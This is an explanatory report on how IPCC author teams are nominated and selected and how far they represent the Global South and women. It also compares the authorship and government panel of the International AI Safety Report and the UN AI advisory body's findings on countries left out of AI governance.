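# Global South representation in the IPCC and in international scientific assessments of AI

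## Who writes IPCC reports, and how the balance is counted

In an international scientific assessment, appointed experts review and weigh existing research for governments to use. The best-known series comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Similar efforts now exist for artificial intelligence, including the International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Critics have long asked how many of the people who write such reports come from poorer countries, and how many are women. The IPCC has the longest available record of who writes them, with author lists going back to 1990.

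Much of the disagreement over the numbers comes from differing definitions. Here, "Global South" means Africa, Asia except Japan, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand, the definition that the climate news site Carbon Brief uses in its recent counts of IPCC authors. The IPCC itself counts "developing countries and countries with economies in transition". Countries with economies in transition are former centrally planned economies, some of them in Europe, so the IPCC's category only partly overlaps with the Global South.

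### From the call for nominations to the author list

The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member states. Every five to seven years, volunteer scientists write a new assessment in three parts. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II covers its impacts and how societies adapt, and Working Group III covers mitigation (reducing emissions). A synthesis report then combines the three, and special reports cover single subjects such as cities. The seventh assessment is under way and should end in late 2029.

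Each chapter has coordinating lead authors, who run it, and lead authors, who write its sections. Review editors check that the writers have dealt properly with outside comments. IPCC statistics on "authors" cover these three roles but not contributing authors, whom chapter teams recruit for particular passages. *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023), an analysis for Carbon Brief, also excludes contributing authors because each report has hundreds of them.

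Selection starts once governments have agreed the outline of a report. For the seventh assessment, they did so in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025, and in March the IPCC called for nominations, with a deadline of 17 April (IPCC, 2025). Only national focal points and observer organisations may nominate scientists, who cannot put themselves forward directly (IPCC, 2018). A focal point is the government office that deals with the IPCC, often the environment ministry or the weather service. Observer organisations are international and non-governmental bodies accredited to attend IPCC sessions.

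The IPCC lets governments choose how their focal points find candidates. Adam Standring, a sociologist at Örebro University who has interviewed dozens of IPCC authors, told Tandon that some countries collect CVs and send them on. Others make a selection first, and in a few "you have to be 'friendly' to the government". One African author of the sixth assessment never heard back from the national focal point and had to apply through an observer organisation instead.

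National practice also affects which country a scientist appears under. The UK government, in *IPCC special report on climate change and cities*, invites applications from experts at UK institutions and asks those working elsewhere to contact the focal point of their host country. A Kenyan at a British university would therefore normally apply through the UK. Yamina Saheb, an energy policy analyst with French and Algerian citizenship who lives and works in Paris, successfully applied through Algeria instead. The French focal point had warned Saheb that competition among its applicants would be extremely tough, so the Algerian focal point submitted the application, with French support.

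The nominations then go to the IPCC Bureau, the elected scientists who lead the organisation. Each working group has its own section of the Bureau, led by two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. In the IPCC's general outline for applicants, Bureau members mark their first and second preferences, support staff use these to draft a list that takes balance into account, the Bureau comments, and a final list follows. The process is more laborious in practice. According to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025), members of that group's Bureau began with 1,019 names in late April and picked 15 per chapter. They then cut these to about nine per chapter, settled the coordinating lead authors on 10 June, and met in Geneva on 30 June and 1 July to finish the teams. In Working Group II, each Bureau member began by choosing 60 people across the whole report. Where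 the nominations leave gaps, Bureau members may add their own.

Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), each team "shall aim to reflect" the range of scientific views and expertise, geographical representation, a mixture of newcomers and veterans, and gender balance. The only number given for geography is "at least one and normally two or more from developing countries". Two people would satisfy this rule, even though a Working Group III chapter in the seventh assessment has between 10 and 21 authors besides its coordinating lead authors and review editors. There is no quota beyond this, and Ko Barrett, then a vice-chair of the IPCC, told Tandon that expertise has to come first. However, the Bureaus must report to the member governments on how far they met the aims.

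The progress reports of the three working groups give head counts of the people nominated and the people chosen for the seventh assessment. Working Group I's figures are in the report already cited, and the others are in the IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025) and *Report by Working Group III* (2025). The percentages below are calculated from these head counts.

| | Nominated | Appointed | Developing/transition countries, nominated → appointed | Women, nominated → appointed |
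|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group I | 1,019 | 193 | 48% → 46% | 32% → 43% |
| Working Group II | 1,541 | 249 | 51% → 56% | 44% → 52% |
| Working Group III | 1,211 | 222 | 49% → 51% | 37% → 41% |

All three Bureaus selected a somewhat or much higher share of women than governments had nominated. They changed the overall geographic balance much less, though they did shift it between regions. African nominees had comparatively good odds of selection. In both Working Group I and Working Group II, 23% of them won a place, compared with 18% and 12% of Europeans and 13% and 9% of Asians, respectively. But few nominees were African, only 95 of the 1,019 for Working Group I and 191 of the 1,541 for Working Group II.

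### Two reasons for wanting a mixed team

The substantive argument for diversity in the IPCC is that people from different places know different literatures and ask different questions, so a mixed team should write a better assessment. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired Working Group I for the sixth assessment, told Tandon that a diverse group is more alert to research from all regions and less prone to groupthink, and that this holds even for the physics of climate. In *The IPCC's Lack of Geographically Diverse Expertise May Be Stymieing Climate Efforts*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Csanadi (2023) suggests that if few leading climate scientists come from the South, research priorities may drift away from what the South needs. This might help explain why money for adapting to climate change lags behind money for cutting emissions, though the commentary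 doesn't test the idea.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line and then use them in negotiations. The instrumental argument for broader representation is that governments are more likely to trust a document if their own scientists helped produce it. Standring told Tandon that the IPCC owes much of its authority to its international reach, and that the process matters as much as the content.

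Balanced authorship is often defended both as a way to win acceptance for a report and as a way to improve the knowledge in it, but the two arguments call for different evidence. A visible spread of nationalities may be enough to win acceptance. Better knowledge depends more on what the authors have read, where they have worked, and whether the rest of the team listens to them.

### The counts since 1990

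About 100 people wrote the first assessment, published in 1990. Eight were women, none of them in Working Group I, and authors came from around 20 countries. Tandon put the Global South's share of authors at 11%. By the sixth assessment, which finished in 2023, that share had reached 38%. Authors now came from 87 countries, and more than a third were women. The United States' share fell from almost 30% to around 10%, which accounts for most of the Global South's gain.

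That analysis counted Japan in the South and all of Oceania in the North, unlike the later ones. Carbon Brief's *IPCC's special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team* (Tandon, 2025) uses the definition given above and extends the data to every report the IPCC has published. The South's shares were close to those in the earlier analysis, at 10% for the first assessment and 38% for the sixth. Over the whole period, the South supplied 31% of contributions, although it has 84% of the world's population. Secretariat records for the first three assessments are poor, so the early percentages are approximate.

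According to *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025), 42% of the seventh assessment's authors work in the Global South, the highest share for any assessment. Individual reports have had higher shares. The 2019 special report on land had 54 authors from the South and 53 from the North. Competition for places has also grown. The IPCC selected 831 of 3,598 nominees (23%) for the fifth assessment and 664 of 3,771 (18%) for the seventh. For the sixth, an IPCC factsheet (2024) gives 743 authors from about 2,827 nominations, while the IPCC's 2025 press release gives 721 authors. Totals change during a cycle as authors resign and others join.

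Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011), in *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why*, counted 4,394 authorships over the IPCC's first four assessments and found that 45% of countries had never supplied an author. All of these were "Non-Annex I" countries, the UN climate treaty's term for, roughly, developing countries. Europe and North America accounted for about three quarters of authorships.

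To explain the pattern, Ho-Lem and colleagues ran a negative binomial regression, a statistical method for counts where many are zero or small and a few are very large. It estimates how the expected number of authors from a country changes with each of the country's characteristics while the others stay fixed. Income per head, population, the level of tertiary education and English-speaking status all had statistically significant effects. English-speaking developing countries had 2.5 times the participation of other developing countries. The small island nations of Oceania fell furthest short of the number of authors the model predicted. Asia and South America also fell short, while African countries had more authors than their wealth, education and population would predict.

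This last finding means that Africa's number of authors, though low, is about what one would expect, or slightly higher, if authorship simply follows money and universities. It also raises an old explanation for the imbalance, that poor countries do not have enough climate experts to send.

Csanadi rejects the claim that Africa lacks the expertise. Carnegie's Africa programme has compiled a database of more than 170 research organisations on the continent working on climate-related subjects. Ninety of them deal with forestry and agriculture, 73 with energy, 47 with extractive industries and 23 with urban development, and some cover several fields. The database is enough to show that the expertise exists. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Africa has less of it, because it counts organisations, including policy and legal ones, while the Bureau selects individuals, partly on their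 publications. Izidine Pinto, a Mozambican lead author on the sixth assessment, told Tandon that African scientists are less likely to publish in high-quality peer-reviewed journals and that this hinders their selection.

The nomination figures are probably better evidence. Between the sixth and seventh assessments, the number of African nominees rose from 54 to 95 in Working Group I and from 101 to 191 in Working Group II, after the Bureaus held recruitment webinars across the continent. Some of the rise is general, since nominations from most regions went up, and African research will also have grown. But Working Group II then appointed 44 Africans, up from 25, which suggests that governments had not been nominating some qualified people. There may well be a shortage of scientists with long publication lists, and it may be slow to fix, as Ho-Lem and colleagues expected of scientific capacity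 generally. Focal points that nominate few people or nobody are a separate obstacle, which a government could remove in a single nomination round.

### One author list, three percentages

Of the seventh assessment's 664 authors, 51.4%, 50% or 42% come from the poorer part of the world, depending on how they are counted.

The highest figure comes from the IPCC's *Gender Action Team* (2026), an internal group that monitors balance in the organisation and reports to its member governments. It counts 51.4% of authors, about 341 people, as coming from developing countries or economies in transition. The IPCC appears to assign people to countries by citizenship. Working Group I describes its 193 experts as coming from "62 citizenships", and the IPCC counts 111 countries across the whole assessment, well above the 90 that Carbon Brief finds by workplace.

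Carbon Brief's own figure by citizenship is half, or about 332 people. It differs from the IPCC's number by about nine authors because the two use different categories. The IPCC's number includes economies in transition, while Carbon Brief places all of Europe, including former communist countries, in the North. Rounding may also explain part of the gap, since Carbon Brief says only "half".

The fall from 50% to 42% has a different cause. The list of names and the definition of the South stay the same, and the only change is that each author now belongs to the country where their institution is. On this count the South has 280 authors, which means that about 52 have moved to the Northern column. These are, on balance, people with Southern passports and Northern employers. (The figure is a net one, as a few authors will have moved the other way.)

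The IPCC (2024) lists citizenship and country separately for the experts at the meeting that planned its seventh assessment. One scientist is a citizen of Madagascar at a research centre in Norway, and so counts as Southern by citizenship and Northern by workplace. Another is a Kenyan at a university in Seoul. Carbon Brief's definition places South Korea in the Global South, so counting this person by workplace instead of citizenship lowers Africa's total without changing the North–South balance. In the author teams themselves, Tandon counts 59 people who work in the UK, of whom 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya, Chile and Spain. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens work outside India, though some of them are elsewhere in the Global South, in Nepal or Malaysia. Saudi Arabia has 13 authors by workplace but only five by citizenship.

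Comparisons over time have to use workplace, because the IPCC began to record citizenship separately only with the fifth assessment. For a single team, the choice depends on which of the two arguments for diversity is being applied. Citizenship is the relevant measure for a government that looks for its nationals on the author list. If the aim is to include people who live with a country's climate, data and institutions, workplace is the closer measure, though a crude one, since a Malagasy scientist working in Norway still knows Madagascar. Neither count records where authors trained. José Marengo Orsini, who has worked on eight IPCC reports, was born in Peru, took a doctorate in the United States and made a career in Brazil.

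An expert meeting held by the IPCC in September 2025 produced draft recommendations, though participants did not always agree on them. One is that the Bureau evaluate whether selecting authors by citizenship or by residence serves diversity better. According to the draft, the choice "can make a major difference" to how many authors live and work in less resourced countries. The same issue has since come up with the UN's scientific panel on AI.

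The difference is proportionally larger for Africa than for the South as a whole. The IPCC counts 15.7% of its authors, about 104 people, as African. Tandon counts about 70 who work in Africa, or 10% to 11%. These figures suggest that roughly a third of the African authors work elsewhere. The comparison is inexact because the two sources define some regions differently (for South America, Tandon's figure is higher, at about 80 against the IPCC's 66), but Africa's borders leave less room for such discrepancies. The authors who work in Africa are also concentrated, with ten at the University of Cape Town, almost as many as at Imperial College London.

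However it is counted, a high share of authors from the Global South does not necessarily mean a high share from poor countries. The category includes China, which has 29 authors, and Saudi Arabia, where five authors work at a single petroleum research centre. Countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income supplied only 14% of the sixth assessment's authors, compared with 38% from the Global South.

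### Women

Gender is simpler to count because the IPCC lists each author as either male or female, and this does not change when an author changes employer. Women make up 46% of the seventh assessment's authors (43% in Working Group I, 51.8% in Working Group II and 41.6% in Working Group III). The special report on cities has 51 women among its 97 authors, about 53%, and is the first IPCC report with a female majority. A methodology report from the same cycle, on short-lived climate forcers (substances that warm or cool the climate but stay in the air only briefly), has 39 women among 112 authors, or 35%.

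How much progress this represents depends on women's share of authors in the sixth assessment, for which the IPCC has published two figures. The IPCC's *Gender Action Team* (2025), published in October, and the Gender Action Team's report of March 2026 both give 44%. But the IPCC said in a press release in August 2025 that 33% were women and that 44% came from developing countries and economies in transition. The working groups' tables support the 33% figure. They list 63 women among 230 authors in Working Group I, 107 among 261 in Working Group II and 69 among 226 in Working Group III, for a total of 239 out of 717. Somebody almost certainly copied the share for developing countries into the sentence about women. Women's share therefore rose by 13 percentage points between the two assessments, not the 2 points implied by the 44% figure.

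The gain is uneven across regions. The Gender Action Team notes that nominations from several regions still include more men than women. Its attendance figures for IPCC sessions give some idea of the regional differences, although these are meetings of governments rather than authors. Europe had 63 women and 52 men at the October 2025 session in Lima, while Africa had 10 women and 29 men.

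## Influence inside the IPCC, and the remedies tried

A place on an author team does not guarantee much say over the text. An author may miss meetings for lack of money, or may attend and find that a few confident English speakers make all the decisions. Two surveys and several first-hand accounts show roughly how common these problems are. There is now also a statistical study of whether the country an author works in affects which changes go into a report.

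### What authors say about taking part

A task group on gender ran the broader of the two surveys, and the IPCC (2019) considered the group's report at a session in Kyoto. The group wrote to people who had worked on recent IPCC reports and received 533 replies, a response rate of 35%. Women were much more likely to reply than men (51% against 28%). Europeans made up 36% of respondents and Africans 9%.

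Most respondents were positive about their own experience, including how co-authors had treated them (90%) and whether others had listened to them (82%). They were less positive about how the process worked for some of their colleagues. Only 65% agreed that people from developing countries were able to contribute fully, and 25% disagreed. More (76%) thought that colleagues treated people with poor English respectfully, but 44% agreed that a few scientists controlled what was written.

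The survey asked all respondents the question about developing countries, so the 65% partly reflects what colleagues saw rather than what authors from those countries experienced. Respondents also reported more obstacles for others than for themselves. Lack of financial support from their own country had held back 31% of them, but 48% thought it held back others. Lack of confidence to challenge colleagues had held back 32%, but 56% thought it held back others. Many also saw weak writing skills (64%), poor access to research materials (44%) and limited command of English (41%) as barriers for others. These second-hand figures may be too high because several people can report the same incident, as the task group pointed out.

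Women had worse experiences than men on most measures. Among women, 23% rated how well they were listened to as average or worse, compared with 14% of men. 52% of women had seen somebody ignored because of their gender, compared with 30% of men, and 8% of women had experienced sexual harassment. Childcare was an obstacle for a third of all respondents. Gender and geographic disadvantages overlap. One woman wrote that bad chairing let the most assertive people do the talking, at the expense of women, scientists from developing countries and those with weaker English.

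*IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) covers only the physical science report, with replies from 152 of its 234 authors and review editors. The pandemic had moved work on that report online in 2020. Of those who answered yes or no, 89% of developed-country authors saw some benefit in virtual working, compared with 66% of developing-country authors. Developing-country authors also preferred to hold training for chapter leaders and meetings with other working groups in person. Time zones were one difficulty, and a coordinating lead author from the South-West Pacific reported that calls late at night and in the middle of the night had damaged their health.

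Africans were 9% of the people invited to take the survey but only 3% of the respondents, or about five people. Connors and colleagues also suspect that authors who had dropped out of the writing did not respond. The survey therefore probably misses some of the people who faced the greatest obstacles.

Connors and colleagues also counted the contributing authors, whom the chapter teams recruit themselves. Africans made up 2% of contributing authors and Europeans 53%, compared with 9% and 39% of the authors and review editors whom the Bureau appointed. The United States supplied 105 contributing authors and Brazil nine. Some chapters relied heavily on contributing authors, for instance to produce figures. The teams' recruiting therefore partly undoes the balance the Bureau achieves in its selection, probably because they turn to people they already know.

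Delegates from developing countries can also be missing at the last stage of an assessment. In March 2023, governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the synthesis report of the sixth assessment. The session overran, and many of these delegates were absent when it ended.

The surveys can give a rough idea of how many people met a problem, while testimony describes what it was like. The Intercept (2022) reported that Yamina Saheb, who joined the sixth assessment through Algeria, was "stunned" by how researchers from the Global South were treated. Caretta and Maharaj (2024) drew on their own time as authors of the same assessment in *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion*.

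*Adverse Climate* (2025), a preprint by 21 current and former IPCC authors from about 20 countries, is a longer collection of such accounts. The island scientist Shobha Maharaj led the paper, and most of it concerns Working Group II. The contributors describe barriers for Southern authors, people of colour, non-native English speakers, women, early-career scientists and people outside academia. They also argue that teams often accept other forms of knowledge only after Western scientific methods have confirmed them. In the accompanying *FAQs*, Maharaj presents the paper as support for the IPCC rather than an attack on it, but warns against complacency now that 51% of IPCC authors come from developing countries or economies in transition.

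This testimony cannot show how widespread the treatment was, because the contributors chose to come forward. The complaints arose even though Working Group II had the highest share of women of the three working groups in the sixth assessment.

Even an influential author may not bring a different outlook. *Patterns of Authorship in the IPCC Working Group III Report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016) traced where the people who wrote the fifth assessment's mitigation report had studied and worked. American and British institutions had trained a large share of them, so many Southern authors had built their careers through Northern networks. This does not make them less useful, and they may know their home region well, but it weakens the expectation that including more countries will automatically widen the range of views.

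### Whose comments change the text

Before governments meet to approve a Summary for Policymakers, the short version of a report, they send written comments on a draft. The authors then decide which comments to act on. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) tests whether authors are more receptive to comments from the government of the country where they work.

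The researchers began with all 4,954 government comments on the draft summary of Working Group III's 2022 report on mitigation. They dropped purely editorial comments, comments from the European Union, and comments that raised several points or referred to several passages, which left 3,646. Research assistants then compared the draft with the revised text. They counted a comment as incorporated if the IPCC authors had made any change that addressed its substance, and recorded separately whether the IPCC authors had deleted anything. Two coders agreed on incorporation in 86% of cases and on deletion in 94%.

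Each paragraph and figure in the summary cites the chapters of the full report it is based on. Crippa and Bayer used these citations to identify the authors responsible for each passage, and calculated what share of them worked in the country that had sent the comment. For example, the US government asked about a figure that showed solar power with 3% of the electricity market and onshore wind with 6%, although their capacity was about the same. The figure was based on two chapters with 24 authors in total. Four worked at American institutions, three of them at universities, so American academics made up 12.5% of the total. The authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind produces about twice as much electricity as solar from the same capacity.

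On average, authors incorporated 31% of comments. The rate was 37% for the United States and Germany and 43% for Australia, all of which have many authors, but Belgium and St Lucia also had high rates with few or no authors. These raw rates are weak evidence of favouritism, because a rich country with a large climate ministry may both supply more authors and write better comments.

To deal with this, Crippa and Bayer used a linear probability model, a regression in which the outcome is 1 if the authors incorporated a comment and 0 if they did not:

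incorporation = β × (share of authors working in the commenting country) + country effect + passage effect + error

The country effect accounts for anything that helps a government throughout the document, such as good English or a large staff. The passage effect accounts for whatever makes a particular paragraph or figure easier to change. With both included, β measures whether a government does better than usual on passages where more of the authors work in its country.

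Each additional percentage point of authors who are academics from the commenting country is associated with a rise of 0.7 percentage points in the chance of success (β = 0.007). On a passage about energy demand, 12% of the responsible authors were academics in the UK, which corresponds to an advantage of about nine percentage points for the British government. When such academics make up about a third of the authors, the advantage over a passage with none is about 20 points. The estimate for deletions is smaller (β = 0.002) and only marginally significant.

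Authors who work for ministries, companies or other international organisations showed no clear sign of favouring their home government. If governments were pressuring authors directly, one would expect to see this first among their own employees. Crippa and Bayer therefore think that academics favour their home government to help their careers, since governments fill prestigious advisory posts and decide which research areas get money. About two thirds of the IPCC authors they surveyed said that the reports influence national research strategies and funding. This makes the incentive plausible but doesn't show that authors act on it.

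Expertise, rather than favouritism, could explain the result. A country that specialises in a subject may have both more authors on the relevant chapter and officials who write better comments about it, and neither the country effect nor the passage effect would remove that advantage. Crippa and Bayer's result held when they controlled for the length, readability and technicality of comments. They also found no effect for editorial comments, and no sign that governments comment more often on passages by authors from their own country. These checks help, but they can't fully separate favouritism from expertise.

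A survey experiment by Crippa and Bayer did not settle whether IPCC authors favour comments from the government of the country where they work. In late 2025, they invited all 1,201 authors from the fifth and sixth assessments, and 225 responded. Participants saw six invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment, and said whether they would change the text. Half the comments were attributed to the country where the participant worked and half to another country. The attribution made no significant difference among academics or among researchers generally. Across all 167 authors in the analysis, attributing a comment to the participant's country of work lowered acceptance by an estimated five percentage points or so. Non-researchers were 18 or 19 points less likely to accept comments from their own government, but there were only 19 of them.

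Crippa and Bayer estimate that they would have needed about 400 participants to detect an effect of the size they saw in the full group. They also suggest that authors behave differently when deciding alone, because in a real review a team shares responsibility and can justify a change by pointing to the full report. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so the case for a national bias rests on a correlation in one summary.

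If the correlation does reflect favouritism, it gives the South a further reason to want more authors. A government with nobody on a chapter team lacks an advantage that the United States and the UK often have. But the same finding raises doubts about how independent the authors are, and broader membership would spread the advantage around without removing it. (The channel depends on governments reviewing drafts, which they do not do for the UN's scientific panel on AI.)

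Crippa and Bayer link authors to the country that employs them. About 77% of the authors in their sample were citizens of the country where they worked, and they do not test employment against citizenship. But if careers drive the effect, the relevant measure of the South's influence is the number of authors who work there, which is lower than the number who are citizens of its countries.

### Reviews, policies and money

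At a 2009 session in Antalya, governments gave the IPCC's vice-chairs six months to find out why too few scientists from developing countries and economies in transition took part. Lee and van Ypersele (2009) reported back that October in *Improving Participation of Developing/EIT Countries in the IPCC*. For the review, the IPCC (2009) secretariat had given focal points nine days to answer a questionnaire, and 38 countries replied. Of the 20 developing and transition countries that answered the question about authors, none considered itself well represented, and seven said they were not represented at all.

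The replies point to failures at both nomination and selection. Seven of 14 developing and transition countries had nominated nobody for the fourth assessment. The Central African Republic had nominated seven experts for that assessment and other activities, but the IPCC selected none of them. All 33 countries that answered a question about regional meetings to gather local knowledge thought such meetings would help.

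The South's share of authors has grown since, but it is hard to know how much the review contributed. The later recruitment webinars in Africa are more clearly linked to the jump in African nominations.

The task group's work led to the gender policy of February 2020, which commits the IPCC to gender equality in its processes, an inclusive environment, and training. The Gender Action Team carries it out. Women's share of authors jumped between the sixth and seventh assessments, which is consistent with the policy working, but the share had been rising for decades and the Bureau had other reasons to pick more women. Progress is slower where governments decide alone. According to the IPCC's *Progress Reports Gender Action Team* (2026), men still led 62% to 64% of delegations at three recent sessions.

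The policy covers geography in much less detail. The September 2025 expert meeting, on gender, diversity, equity and inclusivity, was supposed to have a broader scope. Governments had approved the meeting in December 2021, but by the time its 114 participants met, the Bureau had already chosen the seventh assessment's authors. The meeting's draft recommendations can therefore still affect how the author teams work, but not who their original members are.

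The draft would widen the Gender Action Team's remit to cover region, age, disability and other differences. It proposes an independent ombudsperson for complaints, mentors for newcomers, and monitoring of who speaks in meetings and for how long. The Bureau could consider minimum numbers for some underrepresented groups. The draft also proposes reviewing who can use the IPCC Trust Fund, which helps people from developing countries attend meetings, and whether eligibility should depend on residence or citizenship.

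The draft's proposal to make hybrid meetings the default may not help the people it is meant for, those who cannot travel. Joining online is better than missing a meeting altogether, but developing-country authors were the less satisfied group when Working Group I went online. Hybrid meetings could leave them online while better-funded colleagues talk in person. The proposal would work best alongside more travel money.

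Training has advanced further than the other ideas. Working Group I offered sessions on inclusive practices and unconscious bias during the sixth assessment. Authors generally appreciated them, but some still described meetings that a few people dominated, and Connors and colleagues concluded that the training needed to go further. In November 2025, the consultancy Ernst & Young signed a three-year contract to train authors, Bureau members and staff. It held an introductory session in Paris that December and one for the coordinating lead authors of the cities report in Oslo in January 2026. A session for the Bureau and support staff in February drew 46 people, 16 of them online. There is no evidence yet on whether the training changes how meetings run. Maharaj argues in the *FAQs* that training will not be enough unless the IPCC also provides an ombudsperson and fairer access to resources,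 and selects authors more transparently.

Practical help may do more than extra guidance. Lack of time was the most common obstacle in the gender survey, and 55% of respondents said it had limited their own participation. Chapter scientists can relieve some of this pressure, for example by reviewing literature and helping to manage comments. One coordinating lead author told Connors and colleagues that the chapter could not have managed without its two chapter scientists, and asked for the role to be funded in future. The seventh assessment has funding for 57 chapter scientists, chosen from over 5,000 applicants, so the shortage seems to be of money rather than of willing people.

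These measures concern the IPCC's own work, but much of the imbalance begins in research. When asked in African Arguments' *We're not quite there yet* (2024) whether the panel was working on that wider problem, IPCC chair Jim Skea said that steering the world's science was beyond its "mandate and capacity". Skea said the panel could improve representation in its own activities and encourage authors to use a wider range of literature, and that its priorities were now the quality of participation in meetings and diversity within regions.

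The IPCC has no research budget to build up universities in poorer countries, so Skea is right about the limits of its power. But it may have more indirect influence than the reply suggests if its reports affect national funding priorities, as most of the authors Crippa and Bayer surveyed believe. IPCC authors also choose which literature to assess. Only 20% of respondents in Working Group I said their chapter had assessed any research in a language other than English.

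## The International AI Safety Report and the UN advisory body's case for inclusion

On 26 October 2023, the UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body to recommend how countries should govern AI. The following week, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to produce a shared scientific report on the risks of the most advanced AI, and the UK commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The safety report offered seats to the countries invited to the summit, while the Advisory Body thought a scientific assessment needed people from every region.

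### Who writes the safety report and who comments on it

The UK chose Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. They summarise research on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and code) and make no policy recommendations. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK will provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term host. For the second edition, the UK's AI Security Institute shared the secretariat's work with Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.

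According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), 33 writers led by Bengio drafted the second edition, and outside specialists read early versions. A fuller draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel and to reviewers from companies and civil society, including the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Indian industry body NASSCOM and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda. Bengio and the writers acted on the comments they thought appropriate.

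Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. The 30 countries that the UK invited to Bletchley could each nominate one member, as could the UN, the EU and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Brazil, Chile, China and India nominated academics, but other nominees were officials. Kenya's was a deputy director in its ICT ministry, and Türkiye's was in charge of EU and foreign relations at its industry ministry. Panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home.

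A seat on this panel carries much less power than authorship. Its members gave "technical feedback only", and the writing team had full discretion over the content. The UK government said the report's guiding principles drew on IPCC practice, but it left out the two main powers that governments have in the IPCC, nominating authors and approving the summary line by line. The procedures in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) allow the report to record panel members' dissent. Ireland's representative used this option in the interim version to object that the tone was too negative.

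*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) makes that objection. The paper, which grew out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, praised the interim report but called the process "not wholly inclusive". It said that only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and that the UK had set the procedures unilaterally and given the chair full editorial control. The UK government later said that the chair and the panel agreed the procedures between them. Either way, the host government's invitations determined which countries were represented.

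The official membership list of July 2025 in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* has 30 countries. Sixteen are in the Global South, if Türkiye counts as part of Asia: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. That is 53%, which is higher than the South's share of IPCC seventh assessment authors on any of the three counts. However, the World Bank classes six of the 16 as high-income economies, and only three are African.

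The 2026 edition has 33 writers. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, belongs to an institution based in the Global South. Two are independent, and the others work for institutions in North America or Europe, including 11 in the United States and at least 11 in the UK.

| Role in the 2026 edition | Total | Global South | Say over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Advisory Panel (countries) | 29 | 16 (55%) | Comments on a draft |
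| Senior advisers (by workplace) | 24 | 4 (17%) | Comments on a draft |
| Writers (by workplace) | 33 | 1 (3%) | Write it and decide on changes, under the chair |

A count by citizenship would probably give the South more writers than a count by institution, as it does for the IPCC, but the International AI Safety Report lists only names and institutions. It has no equivalent of the IPCC's gender figures either, because first names are an unreliable guide to gender.

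The panel's total fell from 30 countries to 29 because the United States dropped out. The July 2025 list included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 edition names every country from that list except the US. According to Bengio, the US government commented on earlier drafts and then declined to put its name to the final one. Its reasons are unclear. China, India, the UK and the EU stayed. Taking part does not commit a government to the findings, since the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of participating governments.

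### What the figures of 7 and 118 countries measure

The UN's Advisory Body was more like a commission on governance than a team of scientific authors. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. They came from government, business, universities and other sectors, and served in a personal capacity. Hardly any country can have had more than one or two members, whereas two thirds of the safety report's writers work for institutions in two countries.

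*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN body's final report, is best known for finding that seven countries belonged to all seven of the non-UN AI governance initiatives it examined and 118 belonged to none. The initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting of a Council of Europe convention, and declarations by the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 and the Bletchley and Seoul summits. A country counted as a member only if it had endorsed an initiative itself, so belonging to the EU or the African Union was not enough.

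The report's figures are consistent. Its counts of countries by the number of initiatives they belonged to add up to 193, the membership of the UN. The regional counts of countries that belonged to none add up to 118: 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one of 23 in Eastern Europe, and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

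The figure of seven countries is not very informative, though. One of the seven initiatives was a G7 statement, so only the G7's members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) could have belonged to all of them.

The figure of 118 is more informative, because the Bletchley and Seoul summits and the OECD's principles were open to countries outside these clubs. The 118 countries make up 61% of UN members, and none has a seat on the safety report's panel. But the sample leaves out regional and UN initiatives, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and many of the 118 take part in those. The figure is also based on which governments signed declarations, while the safety report's list of writers shows more directly whose scientists assess the evidence.

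### From the gap to a scientific panel

The Advisory Body argued for closing the gap partly on grounds of fairness, because AI affects everybody and more people should therefore have a say in how the world governs it. It also argued that small groups of countries could defeat their own aims, including global AI safety. If rules cover only some countries, companies and governments may compete by lowering standards elsewhere. People who see things differently are also more likely to anticipate threats that a like-minded group would miss.

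The UN advisory body applied the same reasoning to science. It wrote that some national and regional efforts to reach a common understanding of AI also had representation gaps, which could affect how those efforts choose their scope, spend their money and do the work. The big initiatives rarely took up certain topics that mattered a lot in some regions, such as access to computing power, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups, and the use of AI in war. The body's survey of experts had found that respondents from the Western group perceived AI risks differently from the others.

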